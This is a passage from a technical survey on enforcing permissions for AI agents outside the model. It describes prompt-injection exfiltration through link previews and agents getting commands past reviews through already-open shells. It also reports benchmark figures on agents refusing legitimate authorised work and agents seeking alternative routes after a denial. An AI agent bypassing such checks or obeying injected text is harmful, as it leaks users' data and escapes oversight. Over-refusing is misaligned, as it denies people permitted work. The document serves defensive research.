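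This is looser than the recipient check. An agent that has read Mark's diagnosis may still write to Emily about something unrelated if the separate model finds no trace of the diagnosis. When Shim and colleagues replaced that model with a rule that always blocked uncleared recipients, the shared-page attack still obtained 1.3% of the items. The agent also completed none of its harmless tasks, because nobody in the simulation answered requests for consent. A rule that always allowed uncleared recipients leaked 24.9%. FlowSeal's usefulness therefore depends on a language model's judgement, and its proof of confidentiality does not cover that model's mistakes. Shim and colleagues report that paraphrase is the main cause of these mistakes.

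With the full system, the agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, close to the 75.9% under the best of the other defences. It did much worse when it should have shared the secret. Even when owners were instructed to consent, the agent delivered only 32.7% of the requested items with FlowSeal, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% under the other defences, partly because it asked for consent less often. The tests exclude prompt injection, so they do not show how FlowSeal would perform against an attacker who takes over the agent's plan.

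### Group chats whose members change

*When AI Agents Serve Shared Workspaces, Authorization Must Follow the Audience* (Kolhe, 2026) describes a finance chief who adds an agent to a Slack channel. When a junior analyst asks about the compensation budget, the agent reads the files with the finance chief's credentials and answers in the channel, where everyone learns the chief executive's salary. Kolhe proposes working out what every channel member is allowed to read before the agent retrieves anything, and giving the agent credentials for only that. Kolhe works for Okta, which sells software for managing such permissions, but the proposal matches the one from Bhatt and colleagues.

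A channel's membership can change while the agent is working. Suppose the software checks a channel that contains only Dana and Eli, and Eli invites Farah while the agent drafts its answer. The software has to check the members again in the same step that posts the message. Approvals can go out of date in the same way. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 security advisories from three agent products. In five, an approval remained in effect after the facts it depended on had changed. In the other 12, the approval had never covered the action the agent took.

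Many chat services also show new members old messages, so a check at the time of posting can miss future readers. The firm could count everyone who may join the channel as a recipient. Alternatively, the agent could post a link to a document, and the document's access list would apply to each person who opened it.

Centaur's *advanced permissioning*, a documentation page for an agent system, describes a simpler method that assigns permissions to the channel itself, because members' permissions can be hard to intersect and people in the same channel can reasonably see similar things. This saves a lot of computation, but anyone who can add members to the channel can give them access to whatever its agent can read.

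### Links, images and refusals

A message can reach people who are not on its recipient list. Slack, for example, automatically fetches the links in a message to show previews. In a July 2025 attack that Kolhe describes, injected text made an agent read sensitive files and put their contents into a web address. When the agent posted the link, Slack fetched it for a preview, which sent the data to the attacker's server without anyone clicking. Software that checks who will see a message must therefore count the owner of every web address in it, including image addresses, as a recipient.

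A list of trusted addresses helps only if someone maintains it. Salesforce's agent platform still listed a web domain as trusted after its registration had expired, so anyone could have bought the domain for $5.

Refusals can also leak information. Harness-MU's standard refusal is to tell the user that they don't appear to be on "the authorized list for this resource", which confirms that the resource exists. In the system's instructions to its planning model, mentioning that list is an example of a leak. It is safer to send the same reply whether a file doesn't exist or the user isn't allowed to see it.

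Blocking a reply can itself reveal information. Suppose Farah's email asks the agent to search for a file about a planned merger and then reply to her about her ticket. If the file exists, the agent reads it, and the recipient check blocks the reply. If it doesn't exist, Farah gets her reply, so she can learn about the merger from whether the agent answers. Limiting the search in advance to files that Farah may read prevents this, because the result is the same whether or not the merger file exists. That works only if the software knows who will receive the answer before the agent starts reading. Farah might still learn something from the agent's response time or error messages, which Buckley and Schroeder de Witt list among the leaks that their rule does not cover.

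## Enforce the rule outside the model and test it

These checks need to run in software outside the model. The intersection rule depends on who wrote each text, and the model has only the text, so a developer can't enforce the rule by telling the model to follow it.

### Why the text is not enough

Suppose Dana asks her agent to deal with Farah's ticket, which has a note that reads "Charged twice, refund £35". Another support lead wrote the note in one run, and Farah wrote it in the other. The text and Dana's request are identical in both runs, but the agent may issue the refund only if the lead wrote the note. As Buckley and Schroeder de Witt argue, a deterministic defence that examines only the text and the request must decide one of these runs wrongly.

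Deciding at random doesn't help. A defence that does this allows the refund with the same probability, p, in both runs. It is wrong with probability p when Farah wrote the note and 1 − p when the lead did, so reducing one error increases the other by the same amount.

Ordinary software can read the author from the record and apply the rule whatever the note says. A developer could instead add the author's name to the text, and a good model would then usually decide correctly, but the result would depend on the model following the label every time, even when the note contains a persuasive story. Visible source labels did not stop every model in Motwani's tests from acting on planted items.

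The model is still needed to choose among permitted actions. If every contributor may issue a refund or send a replacement, both actions pass the permission check, so the check can't determine which to take. The model therefore proposes an action, and the software allows or blocks it. *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency*, a guide from the security nonprofit OWASP, recommends the same division. It advises developers to check authorisation for every request in the system that carries it out.

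### From a tool call to an action

The steps below follow Conflux, with examples from the support desk.

1. Intercept every tool call before it has any effect. If one tool bypasses the check, an attacker needs only that tool.
2. Read the actual arguments. The model might describe a call as a small goodwill refund while the amount field contains £3,500. Fields that the model left blank matter too, because the tool may fill them with a default recipient.
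3. Compute the contributor set. Without it, the refund system receives a request from Dana and has no sign of Farah's influence.
4. Query everyone's current permissions. A list copied at the start of the session could still include someone who lost refund authority an hour ago.
5. Issue a decision tied to that exact action. Conflux writes a certificate that identifies the action, the contributors, the branch of the run that proposed it and the version of the permissions. Otherwise, the agent could obtain a decision for a £35 refund and use it for a £350 one.
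6. Recheck at dispatch, when the call is about to leave for the refund system. The call may have waited in a queue while somebody's permissions changed.
7. Refuse if anything changed or any information is missing. The recheck and the dispatch must happen as a single step, or a change could slip in between them.

Conflux does not yet fully guarantee that the action that runs matches the approved one, including its default values. Its certificates reveal an outdated decision or an altered argument, but they carry no cryptographic key, so a program that can rewrite both the certificate and the action can defeat them. The firm therefore has to isolate the software that makes and carries out the decisions from the agent.

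### Routes around the check

Interception is easy to get wrong because an agent often has several ways to achieve the same result. The broadest is a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A firm might check every call to its refund tool, but if the agent also has a shell on a machine that stores the refund system's password, it can use that password to send its own request to the system. The check then receives only a request to run a command. OWASP advises replacing such open-ended tools with narrow ones. An agent that needs to save a file should get a tool that only writes files.

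A broad service credential creates a similar gap. OWASP describes a tool that is supposed to read one user's documents but logs in with an account that can open everybody's. The document store accepts any request from that account, so it can't protect the documents if the agent's software makes a mistake. If the tool logs in as Dana instead, the store will at least refuse anything beyond her permissions. It still can't apply the intersection rule, because it has no record that Farah influenced the request.

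In AuthorityLens (September 2026), Chen and colleagues measured how much such alternative routes matter in 13 configurations of three coding agents: OpenAI's Codex, the open-source OpenCode and Google's Gemini CLI. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the project folder or reading a file of passwords. For each outcome, they used the source code and experiments to find the smallest group of participants that could cause it, counting the agent, its user and any reviewing model separately.

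| Configuration | Possible outcomes (of 599) | Possible for the agent alone |
|---|---|---|
| Codex, asks for approval | 597 | 318 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 |
| OpenCode, Build mode | 537 | 537 |
| OpenCode, Plan mode | 537 | 537 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 |

OpenCode's Plan mode blocks the ordinary file-editing tool, but this affected none of the 599 outcomes because the agent could still change files through a shell or hand the work to another agent. Gemini CLI's Plan mode removes the shell, and the number of possible outcomes fell from 552 to 76.

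Chen and colleagues also found ways to get a command past a review that should have stopped it. In Codex, the agent could send a deletion command through a shell it had already opened, which the review did not check. This left files inside the project folder unprotected. Files outside it remained safe because Codex also runs commands in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach no matter how the request is written. OpenCode had no such sandbox, so a similar trick let the agent delete files outside the folder on its own. The researchers reported these problems privately in September, and later versions may behave differently. They measured what an agent could do, not how often it would do so, and an agent could do more if they missed any routes.

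A firm that wants to enforce the intersection rule should therefore run the agent in a sandbox with no stored passwords and no direct network connection to the systems it protects. The software that performs the check holds the credentials. Any agent that Dana's agent starts must go through the same check and inherit the list of contributors from Dana's agent. Otherwise, handing over a task would remove Farah from the record.

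### Progent and SEAgent

Other systems also intercept tool calls but do not take their rules from the contributors' permissions. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. The policy lists the tools the agent may call and the arguments it may use, and ordinary software blocks every other call.

In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice. At first the agent may only search for that email. The list asks for a summary of recent messages on Slack, so the policy model proposes adding the tools for this. One of the recent messages tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, and a deceived policy model might propose adding that too. Progent therefore compares the calls allowed by the old policy P with those allowed by the proposed policy P′:

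A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A solver, a program that settles logical formulas exactly, checks whether the new policy permits anything the current one does not. If not, the new policy takes effect automatically. Otherwise, the change needs approval, either from a person or through a setting chosen in advance. On the AgentDojo benchmark, 6% of the changes needed approval.

*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents SEAgent, which uses mandatory access control, meaning that a central authority sets rules the controlled program cannot change. Developers label each tool, agent and database, for instance by how sensitive its actions are and whether its content comes from a trusted source. During a run, SEAgent graphs where information has travelled and checks the graph against handwritten rules. One rule blocks any path from an untrusted external source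 to a tool that makes a moderately or highly sensitive change.

| | Progent | SEAgent | Conflux |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the policy comes from | A language model's reading of the request, plus any fixed rules | Labels and handwritten rules | The organisation's access-control system |
| What the software checks | Tool names and arguments | Paths between tools, agents and databases | Every contributor's permission |
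| When no rule applies | Refuses | Allows | Refuses |
| Attack success on AgentDojo | 39.9% before, 1.0% after | 39.1% before, 0% after | No test of blocked actions |

The Progent result comes from tests on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with every policy expansion approved automatically to imitate a careless user. When a person reviewed the initial policy and every expansion, no attack succeeded. On another benchmark, ASB, Progent with automatic approval reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools with names and descriptions so close to those of legitimate tools that Shi and colleagues doubted a person could tell them apart.

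SEAgent also stopped every attack on InjecAgent, a benchmark of planted instructions. It wrongly blocked 5.1% of harmless tasks that needed three or more tools, and none that needed one or two. In both blocked tasks, the agent had to consult Wikipedia before recording health data or registering an appointment. Ji and colleagues suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would fix those tasks but also mean trusting everyone who edits it.

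Labels on tools can't separate authors whose messages arrive through the same tool. Dana's agent reads messages from Farah and from another support lead through one inbox. If the firm labels the inbox as untrusted, the lead's message can block a refund that both leads are allowed to issue. If it labels the inbox as trusted, Farah's message can trigger a refund. Another weakness is that SEAgent, by default, allows harmful paths that nobody wrote a rule for. For example, its rule against stealing personal data names only the email tool.

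Progent could also allow a refund prompted by Farah's email. If Dana asks her agent to settle a billing complaint, the policy will probably include the refund tool, and the agent could then issue the refund within the policy's limits. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the permissions of the user's task. Progent is therefore more useful for setting the task limit, with the intersection rule applied as well.

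### What to do after a refusal

Progent can end the run, ask the user, or return an error message to the agent. By default, it returns a message that explains the refusal and suggests trying other tools or arguments. In the to-do list example, the agent gives up on forwarding the inbox and still posts the summary. But this suggestion is risky if another tool bypasses the check. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, notes that agents are designed to look for alternative paths after a denial.

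After an ordinary refusal, the agent can continue with work that doesn't need the blocked action, such as drafting a refund request for Dana. The software should end the run if an argument changed after approval, since that suggests a fault or an attack. It should also limit how many refusals a run can have. In Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, an automated reviewer hands control back to the user after it blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session.

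The explanation for a refusal should give Dana enough detail to fix the problem, such as "Refund refused: Farah's email influenced it, and she may not issue refunds" rather than just "access denied". The agent should receive less detail because it might repeat the explanation to Farah.

### Ask a person, but rarely

Asking someone to approve every sensitive action works badly because people stop reading the prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment in which the software replaced one prompt in a coding session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the 1,053 paid testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

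Anthropic published these results to support replacing most prompts with its automated reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also worked in a test environment, where they had less to lose than on their own projects. Even so, the decline during the session is hard to explain except by habit or fatigue. The automated reviewer isn't subject to fatigue, but it is still a model and can't determine an author's permissions from the text alone when different authors write identical text.

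More approval prompts can therefore make an agent less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares a reviewer who answers five requests with one who answers hundreds and approves a malicious action among them. Many users turn the prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the actions were approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the command would do.

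Letting users set rules in advance could reduce the number of prompts, but Yan (2026) found in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* that it weakened protection. In the experiment, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of these actions went beyond what the user had requested, such as reading bank transactions. People who decided on each action individually blocked 59.6% of these seven, and people helped by an automated reviewer 53.9%. A third group, who wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four types of action, blocked only 39.6%.

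The standing rules were not especially permissive. People chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then usually approved the requests that followed. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that ran in this group. The session was short and nothing real was at stake, but a firm that sets most of its rules to "ask" should expect the same problem.

The approval prompt also has to show the facts Dana needs to judge the action. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that those facts may not be in the action itself. A £35 refund looks harmless unless Dana knows that the customer received the same refund yesterday. Software should fill in the amount, recipient, contributors and relevant history from its records, because a summary by the agent could repeat Farah's story. The approval should apply only to the action on the screen.

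#### Whose approval counts

In Conflux, a person's approval can't replace a missing permission. Eli and Farah aren't allowed to issue refunds, so neither can approve one. Dana is allowed to issue them, but her permission was already part of the calculation, and her approval doesn't change what Farah is allowed to do.

Dana's approval helps only if the firm defines it as a one-time grant to Farah for that refund, or if Dana issues the refund herself. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that approvers should have the expertise to judge the output and should not benefit from approving it. If Dana's bonus depends on closing tickets quickly, another support lead should approve large refunds.

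### Replay one text under different authors

The pair of runs that shows why a model can't enforce the rule is also a good test of the software that should enforce it. The tester stores the same note three times: under a support lead's account, under Farah's, and with no author. After Dana's agent reads each copy, the tester sends the software the same £35 refund request. The software should allow the refund for the lead's note and refuse it for the other two. If all three results are the same, the software is ignoring the author.

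A test script should send the refund request directly, without waiting for the model to propose it. Otherwise, the model might decline to make the request, and the test would miss a broken check. The tester can run the complete agent separately to see how it responds when a request is refused.

Passing tests are little evidence that a protection works if they would also pass with it switched off. The tester should therefore remove one check at a time and confirm that a test fails.

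| Check removed | Test that should now fail |
|---|---|
| Interception of one tool | Use that tool for an action that Farah may not take |
| Reading the actual arguments | Describe a refund as £35 but request £3,500 |
| The contributor set | Replay Farah's note and request a refund |
| The link to an exact action | Get one refund approved, then change the order number |
| The recheck at dispatch | Withdraw Dana's permission while an approved refund is waiting |

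If removing a check makes no test fail, either the tests miss the problem that check prevents or another check also catches it. For example, the recheck at dispatch can hide the software's earlier use of an outdated permission list. Removing both checks together shows which explanation is right.

### Count wrong refusals too

A system that refuses everything would pass every security test, so the tests also need to include actions that the system should allow. Testers should report both the share of forbidden actions that the system allowed and the share of permitted actions that it refused. A single accuracy figure could hide a serious weakness if most of the test cases are harmless.

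*DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026), published in November, scores agents on both kinds of error. It gives an agent the same request in two versions of a simulated company, where a record shows that the request is authorised in one version and unauthorised in the other. For example, a payment to a new supplier might depend on whether someone has verified the supplier's details. To pass a pair, the agent must complete the work in the authorised version without causing harm in either. An agent that always refuses or always agrees scores zero, and random guessing passes about a quarter of the pairs.

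Zhao and Lin tested 11 model configurations on 100 such pairs. Four of the results were:

| Model | Pairs passed | Violations when unauthorised | Explicit refusals when authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 7.7% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 34.3% | 7.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 35.5% | 39.5% |
| Doubao-Seed-2.1-Pro | 12.0% | 61.9% | 32.2% |

The two leading models have almost the same score but opposite weaknesses. Astra refused nearly a third of the legitimate requests. Neon did most of the legitimate work, but it often opened protected records before checking whether it was allowed to. It then refused the forbidden action every time, so a test that examined only payments and other changes would have missed all its violations.

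Of the 1,115 violations across all the models, 78.3% were early reads, 12.4% were changes or disclosures made before the agent had enough evidence, and only 9.3% were wrong decisions made when it had enough. In a separate set of 12 tasks with protected records, Zhao and Lin gave four models a list of the checks to perform, without the answers. The models passed 30.6% to 86.1% of pairs without the list and 97.2% to 100% with it.

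The models could mostly apply the rules once the relevant ones were identified, so a checklist is a simple improvement. But the simulated company carried out whatever the agent requested, so a checklist alone didn't enforce the rules. In DeputyBench, the company's records are also assumed to be truthful, and there is no prompt injection. Zhao and Lin chose some of the 100 tasks based on how models had performed, so the scores don't predict failure rates in a real office. Still, the number of early reads is a good reason to intercept requests to open records as well as requests to change them.

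### What a finite-model checker shows

Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt also built SLED, a program that searches every possible run of a small, simplified system, up to a fixed length, for one that breaks the rule. The developer describes the system's people, permissions, documents, tools and defence. SLED replaces the language model with an opponent that may propose any action the system accepts, including ones no real model would produce.

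If SLED finds such a sequence, the developer has a concrete error to fix. If it finishes without finding one, the described defence is safe in that small system up to that length. SLED searched five small configurations completely and found no violation. Larger ones quickly become impractical to search. Within an hour, SLED finished searching to a depth of three in only three of 12 generated environments, and one search stopped after about 259 million runs.

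A finished search doesn't prove that the deployed program is safe. The program may differ from its description, and two defences can behave identically up to the search limit and then differ at the next step. The description must also include any agents that the main agent starts. In a demonstration with 20 tasks, 12 depended on what a nested agent would do. Without a description of the nested agent, SLED had to treat all 12 as possible violations. With that description, it cleared seven and found unsafe actions in the other five, where the researchers had deliberately included a faulty defence.

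A companion checker, SLED-V, weakens individual conditions to test whether the security result depends on them. If the result stays the same whichever condition it weakens, the description may rule out violations by construction, and the result is not evidence that the defence works. The system it checked had only one contributor, one action and one permission, so it did not test how several people's permissions combine.

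Conflux's runs on AgentDojo leave the same gap. The agent only read information and never attempted an action that the intersection rule could block, so it would have caused no violations even with the rule switched off. Buckley and Schroeder de Witt accept that the runs don't show whether Conflux stops attacks or how much useful work it prevents. They plan new runs in which larger models attempt actions with real effects.

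## What the rule costs in lost work

Even if the software enforces the intersection rule perfectly, the agent becomes less useful as it reads. Dana's agent starts with four permitted actions and has one left after reading Farah's email and Eli's notes. Nothing it reads later can restore the other three. Security researchers call this build-up of restrictions label creep. A label is the software's record of a text's origin, trustworthiness or secrecy. Under the intersection rule, the label is the list of contributors.

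### Why every source has to count

In an ordinary program, a tool can often prove from the code that one value has no effect on another. If a program adds up invoices and separately prints today's date, the date needs no label from the invoices. But in a language model, any token in the input may influence any token in the output, as Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026) point out in *GIF*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* lists separating the influence of different sources inside a model as an open research challenge. Until someone solves it, the safe assumption is that everything the agent has read influenced everything it does next.

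*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), a Microsoft paper, describes an agent that gives each model response the labels of every message and tool description in the model's input. This is sound but, according to the paper, may be too conservative. *Flowsh* (November 2026), a paper about a command shell for agents, still takes this approach. Each command starts with the labels of the agent's context and adds those of every file and network source it uses. A folder has a single label for all the filenames in it, so if an outsider chose one of them, the whole list counts as partly the outsider's.

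### How quickly permissions disappear

The agent can lose permissions quickly as it reads text from more people. Suppose Dana is allowed to take a certain action, and each other contributor is independently allowed to take it with probability p. After the agent has read text by n other contributors, the probability that it may still take the action is pⁿ.

| Chance that each person has the permission | After 1 person | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
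|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 90% | 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 50% | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | under 0.001% |

The agent is less likely to be able to finish a task that needs several permissions. If a task needs three, and each of five contributors has an independent 90% chance of having each one, the agent can finish it only 21% of the time.

Contributors' permissions tend to overlap because permissions usually come with a job. Suppose ten contributors all have the same role, and there is a 90% chance that this role includes refunds. Either all ten may issue refunds or none may, so the agent keeps the permission 90% of the time, rather than the 35% expected if their permissions were independent. Customers also have similar permissions, so the first customer's email removes nearly every internal permission, and emails from the next 20 customers remove almost nothing more.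 An agent in a real office is therefore likely to lose its permissions in a few large steps. Checking whether any likely contributor lacks a permission the task needs is a better way to predict whether the agent can finish than counting contributors. A poor record of authorship makes the loss worse by adding people who wrote nothing.

### A simulation of several agents

When several agents share a task, each has its own context, so a restriction on one need not reach the others. How far it spreads depends on how the agents pass information to each other. Gregory, Domico and colleagues at the University of Wisconsin-Madison measured this in a simulation that used no language model (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, November 2026). They generated random tasks of up to 20 tool calls, in which some calls needed the results of earlier ones, and divided the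 calls among the agents.

The simulation has two labels, low and high. An agent becomes high when it makes a sensitive call, or when it receives or forwards information from an agent that is already high, and it never becomes low again. The measure of lost usefulness is:

utility loss = calls that introduce the high label or run under it ÷ all calls

If four of 20 calls are sensitive, the loss is at least 20%, even if the label never spreads. Gregory and colleagues then compared each network with an ideal one, which directly linked the agents that needed each other's results and had no other links. They counted any loss above the ideal network's as avoidable. With five agents and four sensitive calls out of 20, the results were:

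| Network | How information travels | Avoidable loss (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Star | Through one coordinator | About 5 |
| Hierarchy | Through managers and a supervisor | About 4 |
| Ring | From neighbour to neighbour | About 3 |
| Mesh | Directly between any two agents | None |

The coordinator in the star makes no tool calls itself, but it retains what it forwards. Once a sensitive result has passed through it, everything it forwards later carries the high label. A main agent that assigns work to helpers and collects their answers is this kind of coordinator.

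Denser networks, which have a larger share of the possible direct links, tended to lose less because direct links keep information away from agents that don't need it. The rank correlation between density and loss was −0.96, where −1 would mean that a denser network always lost less, but this figure compares only nine networks. Longer tasks also increased the avoidable loss in the networks without direct links.

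Gregory and colleagues also increased the number of agents from five to 20, with 10 of the 20 calls sensitive. Utility loss fell because the work was spread over more separate contexts. But every link between agents needs monitoring, and a mesh has 10 links with five agents and 190 with 20. They found that random networks with far fewer links could come close to the mesh's performance.

Giving the sensitive tools to a few agents, such as a dedicated banking agent, reduced the total loss in every network. It also increased the avoidable loss in networks without direct links, because the ideal network improved even more. A firm comparing designs should therefore look at the total loss. Even the ideal network lost some work, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that design alone can't prevent label creep and that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

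The high label is only a rough proxy for a set of permissions. After reading Farah's email, Dana's agent may still view the ticket and send outside email, but the simulation would overstate the cost by counting all its later calls as lost. The simulation also understates the cost because it counts no further loss once an agent is high, although reading Eli's notes removes more permissions from an agent that has read Farah's email. The simulation is better evidence about which networks spread restrictions than about how many actions a real office would lose.

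### How one message can lock an agent out

Label creep also gives outsiders a way to stop an agent deliberately. When a new contributor v joins the set X, the agent's permissions become:

Permitted(X ∪ {v}) = Permitted(X) ∩ Permitted({v})

If v has no permissions, the agent is left with none, whatever it could do before. Even a message of one harmless word has this effect. Because the message doesn't have to deceive the model, a model that resists every prompt injection is just as vulnerable.

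Some people would benefit when the rule blocks an agent's work. Suppose the firm suspects a customer of fraud, and Dana asks her agent to review his account and suspend it. Customers aren't allowed to suspend accounts, so if the agent reads a message from him during the review, it can no longer suspend his. He can therefore protect himself by writing to the support desk regularly.

Reading a message never adds a permission, which prevents escalation but also makes the lockout possible. A developer can't fix this by letting later messages restore permissions, because an attacker could then write such a message to gain permissions.

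*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar "degradation of service attack", in which an attacker adds unreliable text to keep an output's label restrictive. The paper presents this as a limitation of its method, without testing it. Attackers have had little reason to try a lockout on agents that have all their user's permissions, as the agent in the GitHub case did, because those agents don't lose any permissions when they read a message.

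Clearing the agent's context would restore its permissions. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) considers this for an agent that receives a second task while its context still holds untrusted text, and finds it secure but wasteful, because the agent forgets what it has learned. Anyone able to send the agent another message could also make it lose the permissions again.

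### The same trouble in LOMAC

LOMAC, the Linux system that moved a program to a low integrity level once it had read network data, had this problem 25 years ago. The program stayed at that level, and every program it started afterwards ran at the low level too (Fraser, 2001). LOMAC couldn't distinguish a program that was still working properly from one that an attacker had taken over, so harmless traffic lowered a program's level just as an attack did.

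This broke several essential programs. One received network settings from a server and wrote them to a protected file, which LOMAC was designed to prevent. The system's logging program had to copy messages from low programs into a protected log. Administrators who connected over the network couldn't change critical settings, even with the highest ordinary Linux privileges. Fraser put the settings program, the logging program and one remote-login program on a short list of programs that LOMAC never lowered. He accepted the risk that an attacker who took over one of them while it ran at the high level could damage the protected part of the system.

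The rule might not disrupt ordinary work much. Fraser once reinstalled LOMAC on his chief scientist's workstation and forgot to tell him. The scientist was using the machine only lightly, and he didn't notice for 11 days. But that version had only two levels, which roughly matched the existing division between administrators and other users. An earlier version with three levels forced people to use separate text editors for files at different levels. The intersection rule can produce a different set of permissions for every combination of contributors, so its users will probably notice it more.

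Programs also failed partway through their work. *Towards more usable information flow policies for contemporary operating systems* (Sze, Mital and Sekar, 2014) calls this self-revocation, because a program loses its own rights by reading. Dana's agent could fail the same way if it marked an order as refunded, then lost the right to issue the refund by opening Farah's latest email.

*Self-revocation Free Downgrading (SRFD)*, from Stony Brook University's Secure Systems Lab, describes a system that refuses to open an untrusted file, whereas LOMAC would allow the program to open it and then block a later write. The program therefore fails earlier, when it can handle the failure more easily. An agent's software could similarly check who wrote a message and refuse to open it if doing so would remove a permission the task still needs. This would also prevent someone from locking the agent out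 with an irrelevant message. It helps little when the message is the customer's complaint, because the agent has to read the complaint to settle it.

### Work that needs outside text

Many useful tasks require an outsider's text to affect an action. *RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a recipe for Lamington cakes and buy any special ingredients. The recipe's web page has to influence what the agent buys, but the intersection rule forbids any purchase because the recipe's author isn't allowed to spend the user's money.

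The GitHub developer in the August 2025 discussion made a broader version of this objection. He argued that the three features of Willison's lethal trifecta also make agents useful, so removing any of them makes an agent less useful. He didn't think everyone should choose complete caution.

He is right about the lost work, but a useful task is no safer for being useful. A firm that lets the agent act anyway accepts that an outsider may cause the action, so it should make that decision knowingly and limit the possible damage. In the same discussion, Willison said he sometimes let coding agents run without approvals because they were so much more productive that way. He ran them in a fresh, isolated environment with code he didn't mind losing, and was comfortable giving them an access key that could spend no more than $25. He was also confident that most businesses didn't yet understand the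 risks.

A spending limit would also work for the cake ingredients, but it would not protect against an agent that can delete a customer's records or publish private ones, since even one such action may be irreversible.

### Counting only the sources that mattered

An agent often reads things it doesn't need. If an answer would have been the same without Farah's email, it seems wasteful to keep Farah in the contributor set. Several research groups have tried to identify the sources that affected the answer and drop the labels of the rest. Whether this is safe depends on whether the software also removes the unneeded text before the model produces its final answer.

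#### Producing the answer again

Siddiqui and colleagues do remove it. Their method works as follows:

1. The model answers using the whole context, C.
2. The software selects a smaller context, S, containing only documents that a less restrictive label allows.
3. It calculates how likely the model would have been to produce the same answer from S, and accepts S if little has changed.
4. The model answers again from S alone, and the software returns only the new answer, with the less restrictive label.

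The test in step 3 is U(C) − U(S) ≤ λ, where U measures how well a context predicts the original answer and λ is the largest drop in U the developer will accept. A higher λ removes more restrictions but risks a worse answer.

The answer's label is correct even if the method misjudges which documents mattered, because the final answer comes only from documents that the label covers. This holds even if a discarded document contains a prompt injection. The discarded text still has a small influence, because whether the software accepts S depends partly on the first answer, which that text affects. Farah could therefore influence whether a refund goes ahead, but only if the model proposed that refund without her email in its input.

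Siddiqui and colleagues tested this with two Llama 2 models, which are now very old. In one test, each question came with 14 documents, giving over 16,000 possible combinations. The method found exactly the right combinations for 86% of the questions. When the researchers asked the models which documents they had used, the models were exactly right at most 13% of the time. In another test, half of the 40 short agent conversations contained an untrusted document that the answer didn't need. The method removed the restriction in 17 of these 20 with the smaller model and 19 with the larger one. On news articles, it removed only 57% of the unnecessary restrictions with the smaller model and 39% with the larger one.

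The number of extra model calls is a problem. Zhong and colleagues estimate that a typical system with four to six levels would need 16 to 64. The intersection rule could need many more, because permissions can't always be ranked. If ten contributors all have different permissions, there are 1,024 combinations to consider.

The method also prevents only some lockouts. It would drop an irrelevant one-word message. But if an attacker's text changes the model's first answer, the model can no longer predict that answer well from the remaining documents, so the software keeps the restriction. When Farah's complaint is the reason for the refund, her email is relevant, so she stays in the set and the agent still can't issue the refund.

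#### Hiding text before the model acts

RTBAS, by Zhong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, avoids the repeated calls by selecting the relevant parts of the context before the model produces its next output, then hiding the other parts and ignoring their labels. One version makes the selection with a second language model. The other uses a small trained network that uses attention scores, which estimate how much each part of the input affects the output. If the remaining labels still forbid a tool call, the software asks the user. On AgentDojo, RTBAS stopped every attack that violated the security policy, and the agent completed about 2% fewer tasks under attack.

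Text hidden from the acting model can't directly control the tool call. But whatever chooses what the model receives has to examine all the text, and an attacker might influence that choice. Even if the acting model never receives Farah's email, the email could then cause information to be withheld from the model, just as the mail gateway withheld the news of her refund.

Attention scores are also an imperfect guide to which text a tool call depends on. Zhong and colleagues found that most unrelated text scored below 0.2, but so did 44% of the scores for text that Claude's tool calls depended on, compared with 14% for GPT-4o.

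#### Measuring influence

GIF, by Štorek and colleagues at Columbia University, measures influence and leaves the text where it is. It asks how much the model's next token would change if the numbers that represent a passage changed slightly. The score is:

influence = ½ Σ log(1 + τλᵢ)

Here τ is the size of the change, and each λᵢ measures how sensitive the output is to a change in one direction. In an example with a job applicant's CV, a hidden instruction to recommend him scored 82 bits, compared with 27 for the employer's hiring criteria.

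Štorek and colleagues compared GIF with their own version of RTBAS's attention method on runs from six open models. Each score below is the chance that a method ranks a run with a violation above one without, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. They identified the attack text or private data using the benchmarks' labels, which a real system wouldn't have.

| Benchmark | GIF | Attention |
|---|---|---|
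| AgentDojo (prompt injection) | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| MSB (prompt injection) | 0.92 | 0.76 |
| AgentDAM (privacy leaks) | 0.75 | 0.57 |

GIF can also select a few influential passages for another model to judge. Given three passages, Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, did as well on both prompt-injection benchmarks as GPT-5.5 did with the whole run, at less than an eightieth of the cost. GIF needs access to a model's internal calculations, which companies with closed models don't normally provide. A very small open model gave almost the same results when it analysed runs by a model 200 times its size, but the larger model was also open.

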